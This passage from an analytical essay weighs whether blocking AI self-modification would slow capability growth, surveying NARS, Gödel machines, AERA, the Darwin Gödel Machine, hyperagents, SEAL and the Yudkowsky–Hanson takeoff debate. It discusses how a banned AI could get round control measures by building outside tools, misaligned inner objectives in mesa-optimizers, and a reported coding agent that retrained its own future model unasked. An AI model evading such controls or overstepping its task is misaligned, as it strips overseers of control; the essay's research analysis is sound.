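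Wang and colleagues define intelligence as the rate at which a system's problem-solving ability grows, rather than as the ability itself. An ordinary program has a rate of zero, and most machine learning, in their view, slows as it nears a ceiling. They place NARS among systems whose ability grows at a steady rate without a ceiling, and they doubt that anyone can build a system whose ability and rate of learning both grow exponentially. These growth curves are conceptual, not measured, and they leave open how far learning could take such a system. Wang and colleagues also claim that, because designers specify the meta-level, people would still know in principle how NARS works even if its abilities far exceeded human abilities.

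A fixed architecture doesn't keep a system's goals fixed, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. NARS derives new goals from those it has, and then treats each one independently of the goal it came from. If asked to keep a laboratory's samples cold, it might derive the goal of securing the power supply and later pursue that at the samples' expense. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a derived goal can suppress the one it came from, and that knowing the system's design is not enough to predict its behavior.

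They also described their results as preliminary, so NARS shows that the division makes sense in a design for AGI but not that the design succeeds. Mainstream machine learning, which they argued would not grow into AGI, has since provided far more evidence than NARS that learning under fixed rules can become general.

### Known algorithms and no self-improvement

Yudkowsky uses the term "known-algorithm non-self-improving" (KANSI) for a scenario in which the first AI able to change the course of events runs on algorithms that people understand and does not modify itself extensively. Its advantage might simply be a very large computing cluster. In his example, a system somewhat like today's deep learning runs on the computers of a company such as Google and can solve protein folding and build nanotechnology. Its builders constantly monitor its processes and the problems it works on, and they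 don't have it improve itself.

Yudkowsky expects this to greatly simplify several safety problems. One is reflective stability, which is whether a system that can change itself would keep its goals and its way of making decisions. Another is ontology identification, which is finding the things a goal refers to inside the AI's model of the world. If an AI's goal concerns diamonds and the AI replaces its theory of matter, its builders have to find diamonds again in the new theory. They are more likely to succeed if they know what form its theories take. Limiting dangerous abilities also becomes easier when the system cannot redesign itself to gain them.

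A KANSI system forgoes whatever capability self-modification would have added. Nobody knows how large that gain would be or at what stage it would come, so it is unclear whether a KANSI system could reach a decisive level of capability before a less restricted rival. Partly for this reason, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) has not limited its research to such designs.

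People know the algorithm that trains today's language models but know much less about the algorithms that the trained weights carry out.

### Drexler's separation of learning from competence

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the word "intelligence" conflates learning with performing well. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. If a drug stopped the expert from forming long-term memories, the expertise would remain. AI engineers routinely separate learning from performance, since each released version of a system can be fixed software. Reinforcement learning needs rewards to shape an agent's behavior, but the trained agent performs without them.

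This only partly supports the premise. Drexler shows that a system can act competently without learning, but the premise is that a system can learn without redesigning itself. A frozen release is also less stable than it was in 2019, because a model with frozen weights can now learn through its prompt and its files.

Drexler also writes that developing a capability means implementing a system that provides it, which need not change the system that does the implementing. For example, a programmer who writes a translation program doesn't become a better translator. He thinks "self modification" is a natural description only when new code automatically replaces the old and it is convenient to regard the process as internal to the system. In many practical applications, he expects it to work better if a central service pools the experience of many copies and builds an upgraded version, which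 would be tested before it replaced them. Providers who update their models every few weeks or months already do roughly this.

Drexler argues persuasively that a system can gain new capabilities without rewriting itself. But his arrangement only moves redesign into a development process, which AI may increasingly carry out. This makes the pacing argument depend more heavily on its fifth premise.

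### A learner that nobody designed

Training searches through possible settings of a network's weights, and it may produce a network that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the training process the base optimizer and a network of this kind a mesa-optimizer. Programmers choose the training objective but not the one inside the network, and the two may agree only on the training data.

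Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze. If every door in training is red, the agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training record looks the same either way. The difference appears in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. They compare this to evolution, which selected organisms for genetic fitness but produced human brains that pursue goals of their own, as when people decide not to have children. They acknowledge that the analogy doesn't hold up under close scrutiny.

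A mesa-optimizer can plan without learning. But a network can also contain a learning procedure that no programmer wrote, and the regression experiments come close to demonstrating one.

If anything, the objection strengthens the premise, because a system with a fixed architecture turns out to have more ways of learning than its programmers gave it. But it undermines the idea that people understand how a system learns because they wrote its training rule. An inner learner may also be much faster than the outer one, picking up from a few examples what training would need many updates to teach.

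Locking the source code does not address this, because the inner learner is encoded in the weights, which training continues to change. Locking the weights as well keeps the learner from changing and gives testers a stable object to study, but the learner still operates in every session with whatever objective it already has. Etching the weights into a chip would have the same effect, except that correcting a bad objective would then require a new chip.

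### Tools that do the thinking differently

Yudkowsky raised a difficulty for his own category. An AI that would prefer to think differently but is banned from changing itself may build something outside itself that thinks as it prefers, much as people built calculators because they can't rewrite the parts of their brains that do arithmetic. The AI's builders would have to supervise it constantly to prevent this, and they might still miss some cases. The alternative is to make the AI corrigible, meaning that it accepts its builders' limits and corrections and doesn't look for ways around them. Intending not to build a self-improving system is not enough. In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular reported in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* that a coding agent doing routine maintenance had retrained the model behind its own future instances without being asked.

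How much an outside tool matters depends on what it does. A calculator adds one narrow ability without changing how its user learns. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) investigates a more powerful case, in which a frozen model writes robot skills as code intended to run without the model. An even more powerful tool, one that designed experiments or trained a new model on the results, could change how the agent and its tools learn as a whole without any change to the agent's own code.

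Such tools don't improve automatically. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) examines agents that repeatedly rewrote their written skills without testing the results, and the agents' performance fell. After 30 rounds, content that went beyond what the model already knew had a 23.1% chance of surviving, against 84.2% for content it already knew, so expert knowledge was the most likely to disappear. But builders can't rely on this to slow an agent's improvement, because an agent that learns on the job receives feedback on its work and can use it to improve its tools.

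A commenter in an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* proposed a stricter way to keep an AGI's architecture fixed. The first AGIs would run on specialized chips whose circuits fix what they compute, with no radio or network connection and with locks against tampering. These AGIs could learn how they work without being able to change their own design, just as people can read about neuroscience but can't rewire their brains by thinking about it. To install a new design, they would need a chip factory, and their owners would notice an attempt to take one over. Another commenter answered that an AGI wouldn't need a factory, because it could write a software copy of itself for an ordinary computer.

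That answer assumes that the AGI knows its own design in detail and has access to an ordinary computer, and its owners might deny it both for a while. A deeper problem with the proposal is that a learning system needs writable memory, which can hold instructions as easily as facts. Even if someone built the interpreter from the previous section into an unalterable chip, the program it runs would still change in every round.

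Keeping an agent from using outside tools therefore depends mostly on limiting what it is permitted to write, run and connect to, and much less on locking its own code. Those permissions are hard to withhold from an agent with useful work to do. For example, an agent that keeps a company's accounts in a spreadsheet can already write programs, because each formula is a small program.

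## Systems that learn by rewriting themselves

In some AGI designs, the system thinks by writing and revising programs, whereas for an agent that keeps accounts, writing a formula is a small part of the job. These AGI designs provide the strongest case against the pacing argument's first premise, because a switch that stopped them from rewriting themselves might also stop them from learning.

One commenter in an online forum objected that most AGI designs change their internal behavior according to the results of their own thinking, for example by running thinking procedures that they developed earlier. They edit these stored procedures, in a language like Lisp where programs and data have the same form, rather than their C++ source code. The commenter wrote that disabling this ability in an AGI for safety's sake would be "giving it a total lobotomy", and added that even a design without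 the ability would eventually stumble on it, perhaps by using its memory as a scratchpad and its network of beliefs as the logic gates of a simulated computer.

Another participant replied that an AI that can work without rewriting itself is like a pebble-bed nuclear reactor, which keeps its fuel wrapped in graphite. In this view, such an AI is safer than one that must rewrite itself all the time, even if someone could still let the first kind rewrite itself. The participant added that an AI that had to build this ability from nothing would lose time before it became superintelligent. This is a fair answer to the claim that any AGI would find its own way to self-modification, but it doesn't address the lobotomy claim, which is about how particular designs work.

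### Rewriting only on proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the machine's own initial code. The machine's goal is to maximize

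u(s, Env) = E[ Σ r(τ) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, and r(τ) is the reward at time τ. The sum runs from the present to the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value. The search produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs, and it continues until it proves a statement of this form:

u(rewrite now) > u(leave the code as it is)

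The machine then carries out the rewrite at once.

The right-hand side covers everything the unchanged machine might do later, including finding a better rewrite. Suppose a rewrite would save computing time immediately but delete a search procedure that was about to find something much better. Waiting then has higher utility, so there is no valid proof in favor of the rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and resources.

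A full Gödel machine, which remains hypothetical, would have to ignore any change it couldn't prove was an improvement. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so this limit would remain even with unlimited computing power. In practice the limit is far tighter. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Nobody can prove whether the tool would help the agent or confuse it because it suits a different setup.

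Blocking self-modification at the start would do little damage, even though the design is built around it. The machine would keep learning with its original reinforcement learning algorithm and would lose only the chance to find a better one. Blocking self-modification after many rewrites could disrupt learning, because the machine might by then have replaced that algorithm with a program in which learning and rewriting are no longer separate.

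### Learning by writing programs

The forum argument fits AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, much better. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues designed it for machines that have to keep learning after they leave the laboratory (*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2013). The designers supply a small "seed" of code, some top-level goals, and an executive, the fixed program that runs all the others. AERA then writes most of its own programs.

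Nivel and colleagues call these programs models. Each is a few lines of code linking one pattern to another, such as "the gripper closes around a cup" to "the cup rises with the arm". If AERA observes the first pattern, the model predicts the second. If AERA has the goal of raising the cup, the same model runs backward and produces the subgoal of closing the gripper. AERA compares predictions with what happens, relies more on the models that predict well, and eventually deletes those that do badly. When something happens that its models didn't predict, it writes new models. A skill is a set of models that run in sequence, so AERA learns a skill by writing programs.

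Programs in AERA's memory carry out attention, learning and planning. These programs can change, and there is no separate learning module. The executive also records the system's operations in memory, so AERA can model its own reasoning the same way it models the cup. According to Nivel and colleagues, the system keeps working out afresh how to do things, so it modifies its "algorithms" even when it repeats a task.

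If a switch stopped AERA from writing models, AERA could still act on what it knew, but it would learn almost nothing, so the coupling measure C would be close to 1. In principle, a narrower switch could allow new models of cups and block new models of how to learn. But AERA encodes all its knowledge in a single format, so its designers would have to sort the models by their effects. They chose the single format so that the same general procedures could handle everything.

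AERA's builders set limits on rewriting despite the tight coupling. The system cannot rewrite how it manages its motivations, because a change there might let it break their constraints. The executive stays fixed too. By the strict definition, AERA therefore learns with a fixed architecture, much as a fixed interpreter can run a changing program. The forum commenter would be right about what a broad switch does to AERA, but its builders can still choose some parts that it may never rewrite.

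A prototype learned to hold a real-time dialogue with people, using speech and gestures, by observing others do it. This shows that the design can work in practice on a complex task, but not that it leads to general intelligence.

Bas Steunebrink, one of AERA's designers, later worked on controlling the growth of such systems without stopping it. *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016) describes his approach, experience-based AI. The system makes very small, reversible changes, adding to its programs rather than replacing them. It phases in each change slowly as supporting evidence accumulates, and drops the change if the evidence goes against it. Teachers decide what the system should learn next and test its understanding before continuing. If it fails, they teach the material again or return to the design.

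This would give people some control over pace even if the first premise were false, because they would control the lessons instead of the rewriting. But a fast machine could make thousands of small changes in an hour, and its teachers could keep up only if they also limited how much experience it received. Kumar notes that the method requires extensive in-person work with each machine, which is a serious disadvantage for any developer in a race.

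Goertzel's current design, OpenCog Hyperon, also keeps programs and knowledge together, in a central store called the Atomspace. The Atomspace is a metagraph, a network in which a link can connect single items, other links and whole subnetworks. In *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"*, Goertzel (2021) explained that programs in Hyperon's language, MeTTa, are rules for rewriting parts of a metagraph. Since the rules can themselves be parts of the metagraph, a program can rewrite other programs, or itself. For example, the same kind of operation could revise the fact that a bridge is closed or a rule about how much evidence to require before believing a report.

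Storing programs with facts makes self-modification easy, but learning doesn't have to depend on it. Hyperon could apply fixed reasoning rules to changing facts, much as NARS does. Its builders could try to make the rules for learning read-only and leave the facts editable. They would then have to find every rule that affects learning and every way another rule could do the same thing.

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, could change its own methods but could not reliably judge the changes. It stored its problem-solving rules of thumb as Lisp objects that it could alter and test. Ren and colleagues report that its practical success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and others tried to automate that judgment with the "success-story algorithm", which undoes a system's changes to itself unless rewards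 have come in faster since it made them. A self-modifying system needs some way to judge its changes, and its progress can be no more reliable than that judgment.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests as its filter. It consists of coding agents, each made of a language model with frozen weights and a scaffold written in Python. Since the agent's job is to edit code, it can edit its own scaffold like any other program. Zhang and colleagues started with one simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. They then ran 80 rounds, each producing one new agent.

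In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The choice of parent favors agents that score well and have few offspring. If an agent solves a fraction α of the tasks and has n working offspring, its chance of selection is proportional to

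w = 1 / [(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) (1 + n)]

An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine working offspring gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves 20% and has none gets almost the same weight, 0.047. The system therefore keeps returning to weak, barely explored agents in case one of them leads to something better. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

The researchers tested the agents on SWE-bench, a set of real problems to fix in Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The changes the agents made to themselves included viewing a file by line, replacing a single string instead of a whole file, and trying a task several times before having a model choose the best attempt. The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first one. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2%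 to 30.7%.

To see how much of this came from agents getting better at rewriting, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every change, though it could build on the best scaffolds found so far. Another version had no archive and always built on the latest working agent. The Polyglot scores in this table are for the 50 tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
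|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

On SWE-bench, the full system gained 30 points and the version with a fixed rewriter gained 19, so the coupling measure C is 1 − 19/30, or about 0.37. On Polyglot the gains were 24 and 14, so C is about 0.42. Letting improved agents do the rewriting therefore accounted for roughly two-fifths of the progress, and the version with a fixed rewriter achieved the rest.

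These figures are rough. The gap between 38% and 28% on Polyglot is five tasks, although three runs of the full system gave similar results, averaging 40.7%. The full system also cost more, at about $22,000 for a run on SWE-bench, compared with $10,000 for the version with a fixed rewriter. Both had 80 rounds, but equal spending might have narrowed the gap and lowered C. However, the fixed version's progress tapered off early, so a longer trial might have raised C.

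There is some direct evidence that the agents became better at rewriting. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change. But much of the system's success came from a fixed search procedure. People had designed its archive and its rule for choosing parents, and the agents couldn't modify either. Removing the archive did far more harm than keeping the original rewriter. Always choosing the best agent as the parent lowered the SWE-bench score to 39.7%, about as low as keeping the original rewriter did.

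The block in this experiment was also narrower than the one in the pacing argument. The original agent kept redesigning the scaffolds of its successors, so their architecture changed in every round. The experiment measured the value of improving the rewriter. Stopping all changes to the scaffold would have had a much larger effect, because the starting agent would have stayed at about 20%, making C equal to 1.

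That number is weaker evidence against the first premise than it seems. The starting agent had no means of learning, because its weights were frozen and it kept no memory from one task to the next. Blocking its rewrites therefore doesn't show what would happen to an agent that could already learn. A fair test would give the agent with a fixed scaffold an ordinary way to learn, such as training its weights on successful solutions or keeping notes, and compare its progress with that of the self-rewriting agent.

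The best scaffold also helped models that weren't used in the search, but the gains varied. On SWE-bench, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23% to 33%. The scaffold found on Polyglot barely helped when Zhang and colleagues changed the model, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 35.6% to 36.8%. A redesign that one model needs may be of little use to another, so we can't assume that coupling measured on one model will hold for its successor.

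### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that its agents' job and the work of rewriting them are both coding. Getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at editing its own scaffold. People also wrote the routine that proposes improvements, tailoring it to coding, and no agent could change it.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, one that performs the task and one that rewrites the whole program, including itself. It can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling, and the number and order of its calls to the language model. It can't change the model, the tasks, the scoring or the number of rounds, and in the main experiments it couldn't change how the search chose parents. The researchers kept these parts fixed to make runs comparable and keep agents from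 tampering with their own evaluation.

The researchers ran the system five times in each setting and reported medians. On Polyglot, it raised its score on the training tasks from 14% to 34%, about as much as the earlier system did, although it wasn't designed specifically for coding. They also had it predict whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers, and write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds, its accuracy on unseen papers had risen from 0 to 71%, and its score on an unseen robot task had risen from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 that a standard reward function scored.

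In the robot experiment, agents practiced by writing rewards that made the robot walk forward. In the test, they had to write rewards that made it raise its body as high as possible. The best agents' rewards nearly always made the robot jump, while rewards from a version of the older system that people had adapted to the task often made it only stand tall.

With the original rewriting part held fixed, the median score was 0 on paper review and 0.213 on the robot task. C is therefore 1 for paper review and 1 − (0.213 − 0.060)/(0.372 − 0.060), or about 0.51, for the robot task.

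The second result exaggerates the coupling. The first agent scored zero because it failed to give its answers in the required format. That score doesn't measure the model's judgment, since tossing a coin would give the right verdict on about half the papers. In most runs the fixed rewriter never corrected the formatting, though a programmer could have done so in a few lines of code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning how to submit an answer.

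People could also replace much of what the hyperagents discovered about rewriting. When the researchers adapted the older system's fixed routine to the new tasks by hand, it reached 59% on paper review and 0.348 on the robot task. The hyperagents' medians were higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. Builders who want to keep the improvement procedure under human control may therefore lose less performance by adapting it themselves than the ablation suggests.

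Another experiment tested whether the rewriting part had learned something general. The researchers took hyperagents from the paper and robot tasks and gave them a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They froze the rewriting part and let it spend 50 rounds revising the part that did the grading. The original rewriting part produced no improvement in the median run, while those from earlier runs raised accuracy from 0 to 63%. Transferring only the rewriting part gave a gain of 62 points, and transferring only the part that did the task gave 10. Here too the starting agents had scored zero because of the format of their answers, but the comparison still shows that the useful learning was in the rewriting part.

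The hyperagents had added two features that helped to explain this: a record of scores across generations and a persistent memory for conclusions and plans. The system had started without such a memory, and adding one gave it a way to learn from its past. In one entry, an agent recorded that an earlier change had made it accept 94% of papers and had reduced its accuracy to 52%. It then planned stricter criteria for rejection.

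This supports the forum commenter's view that rewriting and learning can be hard to separate. It also suggests a way to separate them, since the memory could keep collecting lessons after someone locked the code that manages it. The builders could even install a memory before the first round, so that the system would not need to rewrite its code to have one. The problem of notes about how to learn would remain.

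The grading experiment also shows that the timing of a block can matter more than whether there is one. An early block left the system with a rewriting part that could barely improve anything, while a later block left it with one good enough to reach 63% in 50 rounds. In a separate experiment, transferred hyperagents that could keep changing their rewriting part for 200 rounds reached 64%. If these figures are comparable, C is only about 0.02 for the later block, even though the blocked version had a quarter as many rounds. The comparison is rough, partly because both versions may have been near the limit of what the underlying model could do with this task. A specially designed, human-written grader scored 67%.

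This is encouraging for the pacing argument, which proposes a cycle of self-modification followed by a pause. If the pause starts after a good improvement procedure has emerged, the system may still be able to make plenty of progress. But the frozen procedure continued to redesign the part of the system that did the task, so locking only the improvement procedure would not have stopped the system's abilities from rising quickly.

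Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't claim to have shown improvement that accelerates or continues without limit. On the grading task, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 61% after 200 rounds, while those that started with earlier experience reached 64%, a difference that was not significant. The earlier experience helped them improve faster, but there is no clear sign that it raised the level they could reach.

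### Changing the learner itself

All these experiments left the language model's weights frozen. The agents changed the tools and instructions around the model, but the same network interpreted the tasks and wrote the code in every round. Zhang and colleagues mention agents that rewrite their own training scripts as a possible next step, which they did not attempt because training a model takes so much computing power. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model could keep learning through its weights if it could not redesign itself.

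The distinction also matters for control. Ren and colleagues describe changes to scaffolds as typically faster and easier to reverse, and changes to weights as slower but more stable. An operator who dislikes a new scaffold can restore the previous code. To undo a change to the weights, the operator must have kept an old copy, and restoring it discards whatever else the model has learned since.

A method's name is a poor guide to what the method changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that terms such as self-refinement, self-play and self-evolution obscure large differences in ambition and risk. For example, a "self-adapting" model can change its weights using a procedure that its designers wrote.

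That is largely true of SEAL, the system that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) presented in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. Given a new passage, the model writes its own training material, such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. Ordinary training on that material then updates the model's weights. To teach the model to write better material, an outer loop tests the updated model on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again, and rewards the material that led to good answers.

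Before this training, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on material it wrote itself raised this to 39.7%, and to 47% once the outer loop had taught it to write better material. If the untaught version counts as the blocked one, C = 1 − 7/14.3, or about 0.51, so about half the gain came from learning to write better training material. But the outer loop was a fixed procedure, so a builder could leave it running and still have a system that learns under rules people wrote. SEAL was also prone to catastrophic forgetting as it moved from one passage to the next.

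The model that edited its own weights in the experiment by Fan and colleagues went further, since no prescribed training rule calculated the update.

Other researchers build self-modification into the network. Schmidhuber's self-referential networks of 1993 grew out of an earlier design in which a "slow" network programmed the "fast" weights of another. Ren and colleagues also describe this earlier design. Irie and others revived self-referential networks in 2022 and used them in 2025 to discover methods for continual learning.

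Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) at Google took a related approach in *Nested Learning*. They treat a model's architecture and its training rule as parts of one structure, a set of learning processes nested inside each other. Some of these processes update with every token, and others much more rarely. A fast one might keep track of the current sentence, while a slow one retains what was useful across many documents. The researchers used this idea to build Hope, a network with a module that learns how to update itself and a series of memories that change at different speeds. In tests of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, Hope did better on average at language modeling and common-sense reasoning than standard transformers of similar size.

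In a network like Hope, self-modification is part of how the model takes in new material, so switching off every self-modifying process would remove some of its ability to learn. Engineers still control the outermost training procedure and could hold it fixed while the inner processes kept running. The model would still learn, but its fastest changes would happen in those inner processes.

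## How much capability learning can add without redesign

Holding a system's outer rules fixed, as engineers could with Hope, controls its pace only if the system gains capability slowly under those rules. This is the pacing argument's second premise. Testing it requires estimating how fast learning alone could take a system past human level and how much an early AGI could gain by rewriting itself. If rewriting would add little, blocking it gives people little extra time, however well the switch works.

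### Whether an early AGI could redesign itself

In an online comment about the word "self-modification", Goertzel mainly predicted that the first human-level AGIs will not rewrite themselves into something vastly more intelligent, because "they won't be smart enough to do that". He knew of nobody outside the Singularity Institute's circle who gave a "toddler-level" AGI a meaningful chance of doing this. One critic replied that a toddler is the wrong comparison, since an AGI could understand its own source code far more easily than people understand their brains, and would probably be better than people at improving code.

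Since then, systems well below human level, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents that followed it, have improved themselves, though not massively. The critic's point about source code applies to scaffolds, which a model can read like any other program, but much less to the weights, where most of a language model's ability lies. The model that edited its own weights improved only modestly.

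In Shapira's interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel predicted that a full human-level AGI would become massively more capable within six to 12 months, and he thought this could take as little as a week if the AGI were not cautious about altering itself. He based this on how well language models already write programs and do mathematics. He thinks an AGI could make its software 10 or 100 times as efficient without any new hardware, and that changes to chip factories might add another factor of about 100 over the next year or two. This seems to conflict with his earlier comment, unless that comment was only about toddler-level systems.

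Software gains have a ceiling, but nobody knows where it is. According to *Why AI may not foom*, an essay on LessWrong, a program running at 25% of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice, while a program at 1% could double it more than six times and a program at one millionth almost 20 times. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* guessed that software could improve by a factor of 10 to 1,000 before slow and expensive hardware changes became necessary. That range includes Goertzel's figures, but both the range and his figures are guesses.

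### Eurisko and the programs that stalled

Yudkowsky's 2001 paper was more cautious than Goertzel's comment about systems far below human level. Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that a self-modifying program with no general intelligence could begin open-ended self-improvement. He used Lenat's Eurisko as an example, writing that Lenat took a "real (albeit tiny) risk" when he first switched it on, because nothing like it had existed before. The only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible, which nobody had checked. By contrast, he noted, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He was arguing for precaution and did not suggest that Eurisko had come close to taking off.

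Eurisko was a response to the limits of AM, a program Lenat built in the 1970s to discover mathematical concepts. AM used a large set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose topics, run experiments and judge which results were interesting. Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM apparently reached its limit because it couldn't discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. The obvious remedy was to let the program study heuristics as another field.

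This proved much harder than they expected. AM made small changes to short Lisp programs that represented mathematical concepts, and the results were often useful because Lisp is so close to mathematics. For instance, changing x + x to x × x turns doubling into squaring. But the same kinds of edit almost always made a good heuristic useless. "If a concept has few examples, generalize it" becomes poor advice when an edit replaces "few" with "many". In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) drew the lesson that a representation's form needs to be closely coupled to its meaning. A system that rewrites itself by small edits therefore needs a language in which such edits tend to produce sensible methods.

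Eurisko, Lenat's attempt to solve this, had some success. He used it on a war game, leaving it running overnight and pruning its rules in the morning. In a week-long run on chip design, it found a very compact three-dimensional memory circuit. But according to *Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Eurisko improved some of its rules for changing rules, these produced a few further improvements, and the process then stalled.

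Hall (2007) reported in *Self-improving AI* that after half a century of attempts, programs either learned from experience only within a predefined area or were general but "learned" only when people programmed them. Some researchers had begun to call the idea of an indefinitely self-improving machine the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agreed that the idea was a fallacy for many particular programs, but he doubted that their failures showed a limit on all possible programs.

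People can now study the best-known failure directly. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding both programs in Stanford's public archives in November 2023. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 provides a version that runs on a modern revival of the program's original programming system. An experimenter could run EURISKO with and without a person pruning its rules to measure how much of its progress came from Lenat.

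### Content or architecture

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were already arguing about self-improvement in September 1998, when Yudkowsky predicted that a seed AI would advance through "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He expected that either each gain in intelligence would make the system efficient enough to find the next, or progress would stop until people intervened or added computing power. Hanson saw no such pattern in human history. He argued that people make the easiest big improvements first, which offsets the advantage of being smarter later, and that growth comes mainly from many small improvements and from a whole economy improving together.

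Ten years later, Yudkowsky explained the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest receives $30 over three years, while one who uses it to buy more bonds earns interest on interest. He thought human history had been partly like the first case, because people accumulated knowledge while their brains stayed the same. An AI that improves the algorithms it uses to improve itself would, in his view, be like an owner who reinvests all the interest.

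Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out after about 1,667 in all, but at 1.0006 it keeps growing. He concluded that self-improvement should either flatline or explode, and that a soft takeoff would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

But the speed of takeoff also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. With a multiplier of 1.0006, the process needs about 1,155 rounds to double. If each round takes a day of experiments, doubling takes more than three years, which is a soft takeoff. The multiplier may also fall as the system uses up its easy improvements, as seems to have happened with Eurisko.

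Hanson drew a different lesson from Eurisko. *I Heart Cyc* (Hanson, 2008) points out that Lenat came to think architecture was overrated, and that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge, hand-written store of common-sense knowledge, in the hope that it would come to know enough to read and learn for itself. If lack of knowledge is the main limit on learning, a sudden takeoff through better architecture is less plausible.

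Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as before, but Cyc would retain little beyond some simple mathematics, because its statements about the world were mostly labels that only people understood. Hanson replied that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if every word they spoke or heard were scrambled.

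In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after a later debate, Hanson acknowledged that Cyc had a lot of content but still did not learn fast. He continued to expect superintelligence to come mainly from content and computing power. He argued that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. He also did not think that human dominance over chimpanzees required a leap in brain architecture. In his view, language and free hands let people accumulate culture, which brings only minor benefits until a species has enough support for it.

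Language models have since supported part of each side's argument. They improved enormously as they were trained on more text with more computing power, much as Hanson expected. But this required a type of network that could learn the content for itself, and nobody achieved it by adding facts to Cyc. That supports Yudkowsky's view that the underlying algorithms matter.

Their disagreement affects how useful a switch that blocks self-modification would be. The switch would slow a takeoff a great deal, for as long as it held, if architecture is the main source of speed, but it would change little if content is, because the system could keep collecting content. Hanson expected a gradual takeoff because useful knowledge accumulates across a whole economy, and a switch inside one system would have little effect on that accumulation.

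### Whether learning has a ceiling

If there are things a system could never learn, adding content can improve it only up to a point. Hall therefore asked whether there is a level of learning ability beyond which a program can improve itself without limit. He called this "universality", by analogy with universal computers, which can run any program. Human-level intelligence might be below that level. People might build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI might build another, without either of them being able to build anything better.

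Hall gave several reasons to doubt that universality exists. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never create a chimp-level AI. People learn quickly in childhood and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world, with no runaway improvement. And any fast learner needs a bias toward some kinds of explanation, which makes it worse at finding others.

However, evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, and it did not stall at single-celled life. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction, can find any regularity in a string of data. No computer can run it exactly, but Hall saw no fixed barrier to better and better approximations.

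Hall was most persuaded by an argument about science. Individual scientists die, forget things and get stuck in their assumptions, but a community can try many assumptions and keep the ones that work. He saw no upper bound on what science could learn in the long run. If people can build one human-level AI, they can build a community of them, and that community would be universal even if its members were not.

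Hall's best example of unlimited improvement is the scientific community, which is awkward for the second premise because scientists learn with brains whose architecture is fixed. The community does change its instruments, methods and institutions, so one could say that science modifies itself. But a switch inside each AI would not stop a community of AIs from doing the same.

Hall nevertheless expected a slow takeoff, because many AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists before improvements could compound without limit. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That prediction, one of his main reasons for expecting a delay, looks wrong given today's coding agents.

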